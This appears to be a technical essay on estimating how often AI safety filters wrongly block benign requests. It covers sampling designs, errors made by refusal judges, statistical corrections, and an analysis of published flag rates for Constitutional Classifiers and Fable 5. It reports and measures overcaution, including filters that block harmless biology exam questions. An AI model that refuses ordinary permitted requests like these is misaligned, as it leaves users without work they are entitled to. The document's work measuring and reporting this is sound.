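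Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation*, studied a situation closer to the outsider's. They used a smaller model as a guide to estimate a large model's benchmark performance from few expert labels. With either of two measures of the small model's uncertainty, the importance-weighted estimate did no better than uniform sampling on any of four benchmarks. The small model sometimes had low uncertainty on questions that were hard for the large one, and those few results got very large weights.

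They used the small model only to form strata and divide the budget. It answers every question ten times, and the method sorts questions into five strata by how much the answers differ in meaning. It then allocates labels by

$$n_h \propto N_h\left(\sqrt{s_h(1-s_h)}+\delta\right)$$

where $s_h$ is the average share of the ten answers that agree with the most common one, and $\delta$ is a safety offset that stops any stratum from getting almost nothing. Sampling within each stratum is uniform, so a bad guide makes the estimate less precise without biasing it.

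With 70 labels, this lowered the mean squared error by up to 28% compared with uniform sampling. It needed 15% to 28% fewer labels to reach the same precision, or 22.9% fewer on average. On one benchmark, its average error was 83.7% of uniform sampling's, compared with 91.4% for proportional allocation and 82.8% for Neyman allocation with the true variances. The small model therefore achieved most of the possible gain, which was modest.

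For a safety filter, an open classifier could serve as the small model, but the published offset of 0.75 would be a poor choice. In the 300-query example, it gives 263 everyday, 32 science and 5 biology requests, nearly the same as proportional allocation, with a standard error of 0.45 points. An offset of 0.05 gives 214, 70 and 16, with a standard error of 0.33 points. This is almost as low as the Neyman design's standard error, and it leaves more queries for everyday requests than that design does.

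Most of the small models in these experiments also came from the same family as the large one. An open classifier may follow a very different policy from the hidden filter, so it could sort requests badly.

The tester can instead estimate the block rates by running a pilot on the filter. Suppose 20 requests from each stratum produce 0, 1 and 12 blocks. Using these rates directly would give everyday requests no further queries. Adding half a block and half an answer to each stratum's counts avoids this, and results in dividing 300 queries into 249, 42 and 9. This allocation cautiously gives everyday requests most of the queries, because the pilot is too small to distinguish an everyday rate of 0.1% from one of 2%. To avoid bias, the tester can estimate the final rate from the new queries alone, or fix in advance how much weight the pilot gets.

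Adaptive methods repeat this process, updating the allocation after each batch. In Marsigli and Lopez de Haro's tests on MNIST, adaptive importance sampling was more efficient than their own method, at 10.31 against 8.97 with 100 labels and 12.82 against 9.27 with 1,400. On the breast cancer data with 50 labels, their method was more efficient, at 1.65 against 1.48 for the better of two adaptive designs. This suggests that a tester with only a few hundred queries should use at most one pilot.

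A substitute classifier can also improve the estimate after sampling. In prediction-powered inference, the tester runs the classifier on the whole pool and on the sample, then corrects for any difference:

$$\hat p = \bar z_{\text{sample}} + \lambda\left(\bar f_{\text{pool}}-\bar f_{\text{sample}}\right)$$

Here $\bar z$ is the filter's block rate and $\bar f$ is the classifier's flag rate. Suppose the filter blocks 5 of 300 sampled requests (1.67%), and the classifier flags 4% of the sample but only 3% of the pool. By chance, the sample contains too many risky-looking requests, so with $\lambda = 0.4$ the estimate falls to 1.27%. The best $\lambda$ depends on how closely the classifier agrees with the filter, and is near zero if the classifier's flags don't help predict what the filter blocks.

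Merad and colleagues tried this on 568 conversations in which experts had judged whether an AI assistant behaved unsafely. Their substitute for the experts was a language model that overestimated the rate of unsafe behaviour by 13 points. With 100 expert labels, the corrected estimates were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 expert labels alone, and their intervals had the right coverage. Stratifying by domain with Neyman allocation gave the largest gain. But about half of those conversations were unsafe, and when blocks are rarer than that, a sample may contain too few of them to estimate how well the substitute predicts the filter's decisions.

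### Exam questions and Fable 5's filter

*Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, an informal document on a personal website with no named author, reports a June 2026 test of Fable 5's filter on a small stratified sample. The sample was the first 15 multiple-choice questions from each of eight subjects in MMLU, a widely used test of academic knowledge, for a total of 120.

The subjects formed three bands. Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics had no plausible connection to the filter's rules. High-school biology, college chemistry and college medicine were ordinary coursework close to a restricted area. The author expected blocks in the third band, virology and computer security. Each question went to Fable 5 in a separate run of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, with an instruction to reply with only a letter. A script counted blocks from the error message, so nobody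 had to judge the answers.

Fable 5's filter blocked 43 of the 120 questions (36%). The control, Claude Opus 4.8, answered all 120 in the same set-up. The document gives no intervals, so the table adds a Wilson interval for each subject and a combined Wilson interval for the total.

| Subject | Blocked | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, philosophy and econometrics | 0 of 45 | 0% to 8% |
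| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0% to 20% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 30% to 75% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 36% to 80% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 48% to 89% |
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 80% to 100% |
| All eight subjects, equally weighted | 43 of 120 | 30% to 42% |

The contrast between the life sciences and the first band is far too large to be due to chance. The blocked questions include one about natural selection in giraffes and one about how the body restores an energy store after exercise. Other conclusions are weaker. The document emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology (15 of 15) more often than virology (11 of 15), but Fisher's exact test, which compares two small independent samples, gives a P-value of 0.10. The document also calls the first band "clean", although zero blocks in 45 questions is compatible with a block rate of several percent.

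The intervals treat the questions as random draws from each subject, but the first 15 in a file may not be typical, especially if neighbouring questions cover similar material.

The main caveat stated in the document is that its rates describe one configuration at one point in time. Anthropic has since changed the cybersecurity and biology filters, so the results for those subjects describe an earlier system.

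The document calls the biology blocks a "mis-fire", but Anthropic has since explained that it deliberately blocked almost all biology queries when it launched Fable 5. Blocks on harmless biology questions are still false positives, but the policy restricts virology. Excluding virology, the filter blocked 32 of 105 questions, or 30%.

The 30% and 36% figures don't estimate how often Fable 5 blocked its users, because the author chose eight subjects and weighted them equally. That design is good for comparing subjects, but it doesn't match any real population's mix of questions. Suppose 3% of a population's questions resembled the four life-science and chemistry subjects, where the filter blocked 43 of 60, and the other 97% resembled the remaining four, where it blocked none of 60. The estimated overall block rate would then be about 2%. The true rate could be almost 6 points higher from this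 alone: finding no blocks in 60 questions doesn't rule out a low block rate in those four subjects.

These questions best represent people running academic benchmarks, followed by students who paste in exam questions. The match to students is imperfect because most would want an explanation as well as the answer. A one-letter answer gives an output filter almost nothing to check, so the test mainly measures the input filter.

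The document provides its questions, the outcome for each one and the scripts, so anyone can send the same 120 questions to the current filter and apply McNemar's test to the changes in outcome.

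## Errors in judging refusals and labelling requests benign

Unless the provider returns a refusal code, a refusal judge (a person, a rule or a model) has to decide whether a response is a refusal, because model refusals and filter messages without a code arrive as ordinary text. The judge can be wrong, and so can whoever labelled the request benign. When the true overrefusal rate is around 1%, either error rate can be larger than the overrefusal rate.

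### What counts as a refusal

Suppose someone asks how warm a vaccine can get before it spoils, and the model suggests asking a pharmacist. *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026) would count this as a refusal because the response only offers a safe alternative. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026), in *Which Words a Model Fears*, would not, because they require the model to state that it can't, won't or may not do what the user asked. Under their rule, "I can't help with that" followed by a full answer is still a refusal. *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) classifies responses by their content, so a disclaimer followed by the requested material counts as compliance, an on-topic answer without the useful specifics counts as refusal, and a request for clarification is ambiguous.

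These rules come mostly from tests with harmful prompts, where developers want a safe redirection. For benign requests, a rule based on content makes more sense, because a polite redirection leaves the user without an answer, just as a refusal does.

Counting partial answers as refusals can raise the measured refusal rate a great deal. Weidener and colleagues sorted responses into five levels. Across all their prompts, 29.1% were direct refusals, 1.1% were indirect refusals that deflected or answered a narrower question, 15.8% were partial answers, and 1.3% had no usable content. The refusal rate is 30.2% if only direct and indirect refusals count, and 47.3% if everything short of full compliance counts. On the benign prompts, the gap is similar, at 18 points. A tester who records the level of each response can calculate the rate under either rule.

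### Phrase lists, model judges and human readers

Identifying refusals by searching for set phrases costs nothing and always gives the same result for the same response. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) defends phrase matching partly on these grounds. It also cites earlier work in which phrase matching came close to three annotators' judgments on XSTest. Weidener and colleagues compared a phrase-based classifier with a council of three models on 150 prompts, and the two agreed 97.3% of the time. All four disagreements were hedged refusals that the classifier missed.

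Phrase lists do much worse when refusals are less formulaic. *A Blind Spot in Alignment* (Quan, Hao and colleagues, 2026) compared judges with human consensus on 200 responses to requests for toxin designs. Phrase matching found only 56.4% of the refusals, while GPT-4o found 89.4%. Phrase lists also flag compliant responses, because phrases like "I cannot" appear in normal answers too. *CompOrca* (Glass and Miron, 2026) used a large open model to label 4.2 million training examples as compliant or not. Of the examples that a popular phrase list flagged, the model rated 81% as compliant on all five passes. The list also missed most non-compliant examples, though this comparison is harsh because *CompOrca* also counts responses such as "the passage doesn't contain the answer" as non-compliant.

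A model judge reads the whole response, but its verdicts can vary from run to run. Each of Glass and Miron's five passes flagged 2.7% to 3.2% of the examples, but only 1.28% were flagged in all five. The judge may also have its own safety filter. In *SomaliBench Eval* (2026), the Claude judge declined to assess 34 of 800 responses, and a person had to label them. The same problem is likely when testing a biology filter, and a script that records a missing verdict as "answered" would bias the estimated overrefusal rate downwards.

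Judging errors can also cluster in the responses of particular models. In *The Alignment Veto* (2025), three people reviewed 500 responses that a small model judge had labelled refusals. The researchers used these reviews to validate a rule-based check, then applied the check to all 218,901 refusal labels. It marked 36.5% of them as probably wrong, mostly on responses from a few models that tend to give long, hedged, off-topic answers.

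Human readers are the usual standard, but they also disagree. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed on 89.7% to 95.3% of XSTest responses, and their disputes were over partial answers. WildGuard, an open safety classifier, matched the human consensus on 96.3% of responses, while phrase matching did so on 90.0%. Sometimes a few prompts account for most disagreements. When a native speaker reviewed 320 Telugu labels for *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English*, 46 of the 68 disagreements with the model judge came from four prompts. A written rule for those four prompts could have settled most of the disagreements.

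### The Rogan-Gladen correction

A judge's sensitivity, $Se$, is the share of real refusals that it flags. Its specificity, $Sp$, is the share of real answers that it correctly leaves unflagged, so its false alarm rate is $1-Sp$. If the true refusal rate is $p$, the judge reports on average

$$a = p\,Se + (1-p)(1-Sp)$$

The first term is the refusals it catches and the second is the answers it mistakes for refusals. Expanding gives $a = p\,(Se+Sp-1) + (1-Sp)$, and solving for $p$ gives

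$$p = \frac{a + Sp - 1}{Se + Sp - 1}$$

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for medical screening tests. It works only if $Se + Sp$ is greater than 1, meaning the judge is more likely to flag a refusal than an answer.

The table applies the first formula to four judges that researchers have compared with human labels. The first two are from Quan and colleagues. The third, GuardReasoner-8B, was the most accurate of seven judges that *Which Words a Model Fears* compares on 2,250 XSTest responses. The fourth, from *Refusal-Gated Decoding* (2026), is a panel of three models that vote. In a sample of 50 responses, it caught all 20 refusals but also flagged 5 of the 30 answers as refusals.

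| Judge | Sensitivity | Specificity | Reported rate if the true rate is 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phrase matching | 56.4% | 96.2% | 4.3% |
| GPT-4o | 89.4% | 98.1% | 2.8% |
| GuardReasoner-8B | 95.9% | 94.2% | 6.7% |
| Panel of three models | 100% | 83.3% | 17.5% |

The panel's five false alarms are weaker evidence against it than they appear. The human annotators split two to one on all five, and the Wilson interval for the panel's specificity is wide, from 66% to 93%, because it rests on only 30 answers. Still, using any judge in the table would turn a true rate of 1% into an estimate of nearly 3% or more.

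### Why low rates are fragile

Take a judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity. If the true rate is 1%, it reports

$$0.01\times0.95 + 0.99\times0.02 = 2.9\%$$

and about two thirds of its flags are false alarms. At a true rate of 40%, the same judge would report 39.2%, which is close enough for most purposes. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive the point where the bias changes direction, which is the false alarm rate divided by the sum of the two error rates. For this judge it is 2/(2+5), or 29%. Below that, the raw figure is too high on average.

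The correction recovers the true 1% if the tester knows the specificity exactly, but in practice the tester has to measure it. Suppose people check 100 answered requests and find that the judge wrongly flagged two. The judge's false alarm rate could be from 0.6% to 7% (the Wilson interval). If it is 0.6%, a reported rate of 2.9% implies a true rate of about 2.5%. If it is 2.9% or more, false alarms could account for every flag, and the true rate could be zero.

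Lee and colleagues give a confidence interval that includes this uncertainty. Its core is the approximate variance of the corrected estimate,

$$\frac{1}{(Se+Sp-1)^2}\left[\frac{a(1-a)}{n} + (1-p)^2\,\frac{Sp(1-Sp)}{m_0} + p^2\,\frac{Se(1-Se)}{m_1}\right]$$

where $n$ is the number of judged responses, and $m_0$ and $m_1$ are the numbers of answers and refusals that people labelled to check the judge. With $n = 1{,}000$ and 100 human labels of each kind, errors in the measured specificity account for about 87% of the variance. Sensitivity barely matters, because its term is multiplied by $p^2$, or 0.0001. If the judge flags 29 of the 1,000 responses, the corrected rate is 1.0%, and the full interval, which also adjusts for small counts, runs from 0% to 3.7%.

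Judging more responses would hardly help, but labelling answered requests would. Lee and colleagues propose a small pilot, with about ten labels of each kind, to decide how to split the rest. But measuring a 2% false alarm rate to within half a point takes about 3,000 labelled answers. A tester with the budget for that many labels could instead have people read all 1,000 responses.

### Prediction-powered inference

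Prediction-powered inference, introduced earlier for substitute classifiers, also works with a refusal judge. It combines many judged responses with a few human labels, and the tester doesn't need to estimate the judge's sensitivity or specificity. With $\lambda = 1$ in the earlier formula, the tester subtracts the judge's average error on a random, human-labelled subset from the judge's refusal rate across all responses. For example, a judge might flag 5% of 1,000 responses as refusals. If it flags 10 of the 200 labelled responses but people find 6 refusals among them, it overstates the rate by 2 percentage points, so the estimate is 3%.

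*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this estimate has a smaller variance than Rogan-Gladen in large samples. But it can still have a larger variance than an estimate from the human labels alone. In the 1% example, the paper's formulas imply that the labelled subset contributes about twice as much variance as the human-only estimate has, because the judge's false alarms are more common than real refusals. Lowering the weight $\lambda$ fixes this. With the best weight, no other method using the same data is more precise in large samples.

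How much the judge then helps depends on $\rho^2$, the squared correlation between its verdicts and the human ones. Arawjo gives the number of human labels that would be equally informative without a judge:

$$N_{\text{eff}} = \frac{N_{\text{lab}}}{1-\rho^2\,(1-N_{\text{lab}}/N)}$$

At a true rate of 40%, the judge with 95% sensitivity and 98% specificity has a $\rho^2$ of 0.87, and human labels on 100 of 1,000 responses give about the same precision as 460 human labels would without the judge. At a true rate of 1%, the same judge still matches human labels on 98% of responses, but its $\rho^2$ is only 0.30 and the 100 labels are equivalent to about 137. Arawjo recommends a $\rho^2$ of at least 0.4 and considers a judge below 0.2 not worth using.

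Arawjo also sets a minimum of 15 human labels, recommends at least 30, and requires that the tester draw them at random and not use them to tune the judge. These minimums are too low for rare refusals. At a true refusal rate of 1%, 15 randomly drawn responses have an 86% chance of including no refusals, and 30 have a 74% chance. Without any refusals in the sample, the judge and the human readers may agree on every labelled response. If they do, the correction treats the judge as perfect. Arawjo suggests adding two invented items to the labelled set in that case, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

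The correction is still necessary when agreement is high. Cohen's kappa measures agreement beyond chance, and many papers would call a kappa of 0.81 "almost perfect". In one of Arawjo's simulations with yes-or-no labels, a judge with that kappa produced false findings about 37% of the time instead of the intended 5%.

### When the corrections fail

The two corrections depend on different assumptions. Prediction-powered inference needs human labels for a random subset of the responses under test. Lee and colleagues show that it can be biased if the labels come from elsewhere, such as from a set where half the responses are refusals. Rogan-Gladen remains valid with such labels as long as the judge's error rates depend only on whether the response is a refusal. This is useful when refusals are rare, because a tester can collect 100 of them from stricter models and measure the judge's sensitivity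 once.

However, the assumption often fails. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, measured how well a judge could tell right from wrong answers to biology questions. The judge's $Se+Sp-1$, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect judging, was 0.38 on one model's answers and 0.09 on another's. Correcting both models' results with the judge's error rates from only one of them could make the more accurate model look worse with high confidence. Refusals are usually easier to judge than biology answers, but when refusals are rare, even a small difference in the judge's error rates can seriously distort the estimate. If the judge's specificity is 98% on an old model's responses and 97% on a new one's, correcting both with the old figure makes the new model's true refusal rate of 1% appear to be 2.1%.

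Neither correction helps much when the judge flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (Zhang, Wang and Lei, 2026) describes an automated quality check on a food-ordering agent. The check failed none of 100 conversations, though human reviewers confirmed 23 defects in them. With $a = 0$, the Rogan-Gladen estimate is zero or negative whatever the sensitivity. A report of no refusals from an untested judge is therefore weak evidence that there were none.

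### Requests wrongly labelled benign

A perfect refusal judge would not help if the requests themselves carry the wrong labels. Let $c$ be the share of "benign" requests that in fact break the filter's policy, $d$ the share of those that the filter catches, and $f$ the true false positive rate. The measured rate is

$$(1-c)f + c\,d$$

If 1% of the requests labelled benign actually break the policy and the filter blocks 90% of those, a true overrefusal rate of 0.1% appears as 1.0%. Nine tenths of the apparent mistakes are then correct blocks, and a filter that caught more violations would score worse.

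Subtracting an estimate of $c\,d$ has the same problem as Rogan-Gladen. If an expert rechecks 100 random requests and finds one that breaks the policy, the true share could be from 0.2% to 5.4%. At the upper end, correct blocks alone would produce a measured overrefusal rate of almost 5%.

Rechecking only the blocked requests costs far less than rechecking the whole set. In a set of 10,000 requests with the rates above, the filter blocks about 10 benign requests and 90 violating ones. An expert can remove the 90 by reading those 100 requests, which costs $2,500 at the earlier price of $25 a label. Reading the whole set would cost $250,000. The 10 violating requests that got through stay in the denominator but barely change the estimate. In a sample of 300 with three blocks, rechecking the blocks costs $75. If two of the three requests break the policy, the estimate falls from 1% to 0.3%.

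The expert should not know which requests the filter blocked, because knowing that a request was blocked can make it look more suspicious. Mixing in an equal number of unblocked requests and hiding the outcomes prevents this bias.

Rechecking blocked requests can't reveal the opposite mistake, which is leaving out benign requests because they looked dangerous. A cautious labeller who discards every question about pathogens discards the benign requests that a biology filter is most likely to block, so the measured rate will be too low. The tester can have a second expert review a sample of the discarded requests.

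### When experts disagree

Dual-use requests may have no correct label. Two virologists can read the same question about viral growth and disagree about whether a policy allows it, especially when the company hasn't published the detailed rules. One may also be judging whether the request is legitimate science, while the other judges whether a stranger should get an answer. The labelling instructions should state which policy to apply and who the user is supposed to be.

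Any remaining disagreement belongs in the result. Suppose three experts label 300 requests:

| Experts' labels | Requests | Blocked |
|---|---|---|
| All three say benign | 240 | 6 |
| Split | 40 | 22 |
| All three say not benign | 20 | 18 |

Under a strict rule, a request counts as benign only if all three experts label it benign, and the false positive rate is 6/240, or 2.5%. Under a lenient rule, one vote is enough, and the rate is 28/280, or 10%. The Wilson intervals, 1.2% to 5.3% and 7.0% to 14.1%, don't overlap. The choice of rule therefore matters more here than sampling error, and sending more requests would not remove the difference between the two rates. Readers would not see this difference if only the majority label were reported.

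The strict rate is useful for answering critics who suspect that the test includes dangerous requests, but the lenient rate is closer to what researchers experience when their requests fall near the boundary between benign and dangerous. A benchmark limited to prompts that its reviewers agree are benign tends to give roughly the strict rate.

If experts are too expensive, fixed rules can provide a similar range. Weidener and colleagues use a "borderline" tier, between benign and dual-use, for proteins from organisms that require high-containment laboratories or that the World Health Organization lists as priority pathogens. A tester can calculate the overrefusal rate once with only the benign tier and once with the benign and borderline tiers combined.

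### Reading every apparent block

For small samples, the best correction is usually to have people read every response that the judge flags, plus a random sample of the rest. If the judge flags $F$ of $N$ responses and readers confirm $R$ of them, and if readers then find $k$ refusals among $m$ random unflagged responses, the estimated rate is

$$\hat p = \frac{1}{N}\left[R + (N-F)\,\frac{k}{m}\right]$$

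In the earlier example, the judge flagged 29 of 1,000 responses. Suppose people read all 29 and confirm 9 as refusals. This removes the false alarms without requiring an estimate of the judge's specificity. If the judge missed no refusals, the Wilson interval is 0.5% to 1.7%, compared with 0% to 3.7% from the Rogan-Gladen correction, which used 200 human labels.

The judge may have missed some refusals, though, so the random sample checks for them. Finding no refusals in 300 unflagged responses shows with 95% confidence that the refusal rate among all unflagged responses is below 1%. There could still be nearly as many missed refusals as confirmed ones, so showing that the overall rate is below 1% would require reading more responses.

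Skipping this check can leave many real cases uncounted. Glass and Miron had people label 150 of the examples that their judge had rated compliant on all five passes, and found 4 that were not. That is under 3%, but this group made up 95% of the data, so the judge's unanimous non-compliance label would have caught only about 30% of all non-compliant examples. Because the sample contained only 4 misses, that share could be anywhere from about 15% to 53%, and Glass and Miron decline to estimate it.

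Their results also suggest a better rule, which is to run the judge several times and read every response it flags at least once. Of the responses that the judge flagged on only one of five passes, people judged 55% non-compliant. Following this rule would have meant reading about 5% of the data.

Readers miss things too. In *Catching One in Five*, two people independently reviewed 80 conversations for defects and disagreed on eight. In seven of those eight, one of them had overlooked a real defect. A second reader is therefore worth paying for, at least for the flagged responses and any that the first reader found unclear.

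At a minute per response, one person can read 300 responses in five hours. Many of the tests described so far are no larger than that, and using a model judge for them saves little time and adds an error that is hard to measure.

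## Flag rates on live traffic

The company that operates a filter logs every block, so it can count blocks across millions of real requests without a refusal judge. It can also break the counts down by topic, account and filter version, and check how close each request came to the blocking threshold. If it stores the filter's scores, it can calculate how many requests a stricter or looser threshold would have blocked.

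But the logs don't contain labels. They can show that the filter blocked a question about snake venom, but not whether the policy allowed the question. The company therefore knows its flag rate almost exactly but still has to estimate its false positive rate.

### What a flag rate implies

Let $v$ be the share of traffic that violates the policy, $D$ the detection rate (the share of violating requests that the filter blocks) and $f$ the false positive rate. Every block falls on either a violating or a benign request, so the flag rate is

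$$F = vD + (1-v)f \quad\Rightarrow\quad f = \frac{F - vD}{1-v}$$

If a filter flags 0.05% of traffic and catches 95% of the 0.02% that violates the policy, violating requests account for 0.019 percentage points of the flag rate. The other 0.031 points come from benign requests, which make up nearly all traffic, so the false positive rate is also 0.031%. About 62% of the flagged requests are mistakes.

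The same flag rate fits very different filters:

| Violating share of traffic | Detection rate | False positive rate | Share of blocks that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02% | 95% | 0.031% | 62% |
| 0.02% | 50% | 0.040% | 80% |
| 0.04% | 95% | 0.012% | 24% |
| 0.05% | 95% | 0.0025% | 5% |

Without labels, the flag rate gives only an upper bound on the false positive rate. The bound holds as long as the filter blocks violating requests more often than it blocks requests in general.

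Labelling a random sample of the blocked requests gives a much better estimate. If a share $s$ of blocks fall on benign requests, then $f = Fs/(1-v)$, or roughly $Fs$ when violations are rare. Suppose experts label 200 blocked requests for $5,000 and find that 124 are benign. The share is 62%, with a Wilson interval of 55% to 68%, so the false positive rate is between 0.028% and 0.034%. An outsider would need to send about a million random benign requests to get the same precision. Labelling errors also affect the estimate less here than in an outsider's sample. If the experts mislabel 5% of the benign requests and 5% of the violating ones, the estimate only moves from 0.031% to 0.030%.

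Labelled blocks can't show the detection rate, because the violations that the filter missed are in the other 99.95% of traffic. The company also has to be able to read the blocked requests to label them. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to identify false positives. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*, from September, lets eligible business customers avoid this retention. Under a system planned for later, these customers will store the data themselves and, by default, do any human review. A random sample of the blocks that Anthropic can read may then miss the customers with the most specialised work. User complaints can't make up for this, since people have little reason to report a block they think was correct.

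### Nineteen conversations out of 5,000

Anthropic has published unusually detailed flag rates for its Constitutional Classifiers, a family of filters. They are trained on examples that a model generates from a constitution, a written list of allowed and restricted content. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2025) reports that a prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, the company's chat service. With a flag rate that high, labeling the traffic would barely change the estimated false positive rate. Even if 1% of the traffic had violated the policy and the prototype had caught all of it, the false positive rate would have been about 43%.

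An improved filter for requests about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons refused about 1.74% of traffic. Sharma and colleagues call this a false-positive rate, but it is a flag rate unless someone first removed the violating requests. The two rates are probably close, since probably few Claude.ai users were asking for help with such weapons.

A narrower filter, for chemical weapons only, raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points on a random sample of 5,000 conversations, a net increase of 19 refusals. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the blog post that accompanied the paper, describes the increase as not statistically significant. The published error bars use the normal approximation, as the Wald interval does.

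If we treat the results with and without the filter as two independent samples, the 0.38-point increase is significant at the usual level only if the model refused less than about 0.8% of the time without the filter.

But the two sets of results came from the same conversations, so a paired analysis makes more sense. Its result depends on how many refusals occurred only with the filter and how many only without it, and Sharma and colleagues give only the net change for this sample. If they saved the model's answers and then ran the filter over them, the filter could only add refusals. The counts would then be 19 and 0, and McNemar's exact test would give a P-value of about 0.000004. If the model instead wrote new answers for the filtered run, random variation would produce changes in both directions. Counts of 60 and 41, for example, would give the same net increase of 19 but a P-value of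 0.07.

The first design seems more likely, because the team used it for a separate test on 1,000 chemistry-related conversations from WildChat, a public log of chatbot use. The model refused 3.6% of them by itself, and the filter then blocked another 3.4%. If the main test worked the same way, even one added block would prove that the filter adds refusals, and 19 in 5,000 gives a Wilson interval of 0.24% to 0.59% for the size of the increase. The increase would then be small but certainly real, whereas the phrase "not statistically significant" suggests there may be none.

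### A month of shadow deployment

In a shadow deployment, a filter checks live traffic and records what it would have blocked but doesn't block anything, so the company can measure the flag rate without inconveniencing anyone. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) reports a shadow deployment of a newer filter on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 1, 2025 to January 1, 2026, with a flag rate of 0.05%. At that rate, a sample of 5,000 queries would contain only two or three flagged ones on average, so measuring a rate this low requires a far larger sample than the 2025 test used.

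Cunningham and colleagues describe 0.05% as substantially lower than the earlier 0.38%. Other baselines from the two papers give quite different pictures:

| Baseline | Refusal figure | Change to 0.050% |
|---|---|---|
| 2025 filter for all four weapon types | 1.74% | 97% lower |
| 2025 filter for chemical weapons only | 0.38 points | 87% lower |
| Older design, as rebuilt for the 2026 paper | 0.073% | 32% lower |
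| Two-stage filter from the 2026 paper | 0.036% | 39% higher |

The 0.38 figure is a poor baseline for the newer filter's 0.05% flag rate. It measures an increase over what the model already refused, covers only chemical weapons rather than all four types, and counts conversations rather than queries. If each query had an independent 0.05% chance of a flag, a conversation of about eight queries would have a 0.4% chance of at least one. The difference in units alone could therefore account for the whole apparent improvement.

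The 0.073% figure is a better comparison because it comes from the same paper and covers the same weapon types. But the older design guarded Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the newer one Sonnet 4.5, and the two models may have had different users. The measurement period is also unclear, because the main text attributes the 0.05% to a month of shadow deployment, while a figure caption gives the first week after deployment for the refusal rates. Running both filters in shadow on the same requests, and having experts label the requests on which the filters disagree, would give a cleaner comparison.

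A company can also lower a flag rate without improving the filter, by raising the blocking threshold. For the 2025 chemical-weapons filter, Sharma and colleagues allowed up to 0.5 percentage points of extra false positives on multi-turn WildChat conversations, and up to 5% on single questions. Cunningham and colleagues set the older design's threshold to refuse 0.1% of WildChat. That stricter limit, rather than a better design, probably explains much of the drop from the 2025 figures to 0.073%.

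Even a perfectly matched comparison of flag rates would leave the false positive rate uncertain. If 0.02% of traffic violated the policy and both filters caught 95% of it, the drop in the flag rate from 0.073% to 0.050% would mean false positives fell by 43%, from 0.054% to 0.031% of traffic. If the newer filter instead caught only half of the violations, false positives would have fallen by 26%, to 0.040%, and the rest of the drop would come from missed violations.

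### From sessions to requests

For Fable 5, Anthropic reported a rate per session. At launch in June 2026, the safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average. To convert this into a rate per request, let $q$ be the chance that the filter blocks any one request, and suppose that every session has $k$ requests and that blocks are independent. The chance of at least one block in a session is $1-(1-q)^k$. Setting this to 5% gives

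$$q = 1 - 0.95^{1/k}$$

For sessions of 20 requests, $q$ is 0.26%. The answer depends heavily on the length of a session:

| Requests per session | Flag rate per request if 5% of sessions have a block |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 1.0% |
| 20 | 0.26% |
| 100 | 0.05% |

In the last row, Fable 5's filters would have the same flag rate per request as the filter in the 2026 paper, even though Fable 5's were deliberately strict and covered far more topics. A reader who saw only "5%" and "0.05%" would think the rates differed by a factor of 100. Long coding sessions can easily contain 100 requests, but Anthropic's post doesn't show how sessions varied in length, so outsiders can't tell which row is closest.

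Blocks within a session are not independent, either. If 5% of sessions are affected and each session has 20 requests, the flag rate could be as low as 0.25%, with one block per affected session, or as high as 5%, with every request in those sessions blocked. Fable 5's fallback rules make the low end more plausible, but that rate understates how many requests the weaker model answers. According to Anthropic's help page, a conversation in the Claude apps stays on the weaker Opus model after a fallback unless the user switches back. If the user doesn't switch back and the one block is equally likely to fall anywhere in the session, the weaker model answers 10.5 of the 20 requests on average. Across all sessions, about 2.6% of requests would then get a weaker answer, roughly ten times the share that the filter blocked.

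The launch figure also became outdated quickly. Anthropic published it on the day of release, so it must describe earlier traffic, perhaps from customers with early access, and not the general public's. Three weeks later, Anthropic introduced a stricter cybersecurity filter, so the share of sessions with a fallback could have risen above 5% in July without contradicting anything the company had said.

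### Percentage cuts without a starting point

Since launch, Anthropic has mostly reported relative changes. The best known is its August figure of about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. The announcement doesn't include the share of sessions affected before or after the update, so the reduction could be from 3% to 0.45%, for example, or from 0.3% to 0.045%.

The effect on the overall fallback rate is just as uncertain. If 5% of sessions had a fallback and biology caused half of them, an 85% cut in biology fallbacks would lower the overall rate to about 2.9%. If biology caused a tenth of them, the rate would fall only to about 4.6%, and most users would notice no difference.

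Outsiders can roughly infer one absolute rate, because Fable 5 launched with almost all biology queries blocked. If the filter initially blocked 95% to 100% of them, an 85% cut leaves about 14% to 15% blocked. This assumes the test used the same mix of biology questions before and after, and that nearly all the fallbacks it counted came from biology questions. The remaining blocks also include dual-use requests that the policy still restricts, so 15% is an upper bound on the rate of mistaken blocks.

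In September, Anthropic instead described the same 85% as a cut in fallbacks for benign requests about elementary biology and medicine. The two descriptions usually give different numbers. If 1,000 biology fallbacks at launch included 800 for elementary questions and 200 for dual-use research that remains blocked, an 85% cut in the elementary ones would leave 120. Total biology fallbacks would then fall to 320, or by 68%. Both descriptions can be right only if dual-use research made up a very small share of the fallbacks. That is possible, since far more people ask about lab results than about virology, but one of the descriptions may be imprecise.

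The cybersecurity figures have the same ambiguity. The September post first says that the new safeguards block "60% fewer false positives", but later describes around 60% fewer interventions per session in Claude Code, and interventions include correct blocks. The company had also begun to let Fable 5.1 search for software vulnerabilities, so some requests that used to violate the policy no longer did. This lowers $v$ in the identity, so the flag rate can fall even if the filter is no better at telling benign requests from violating ones.

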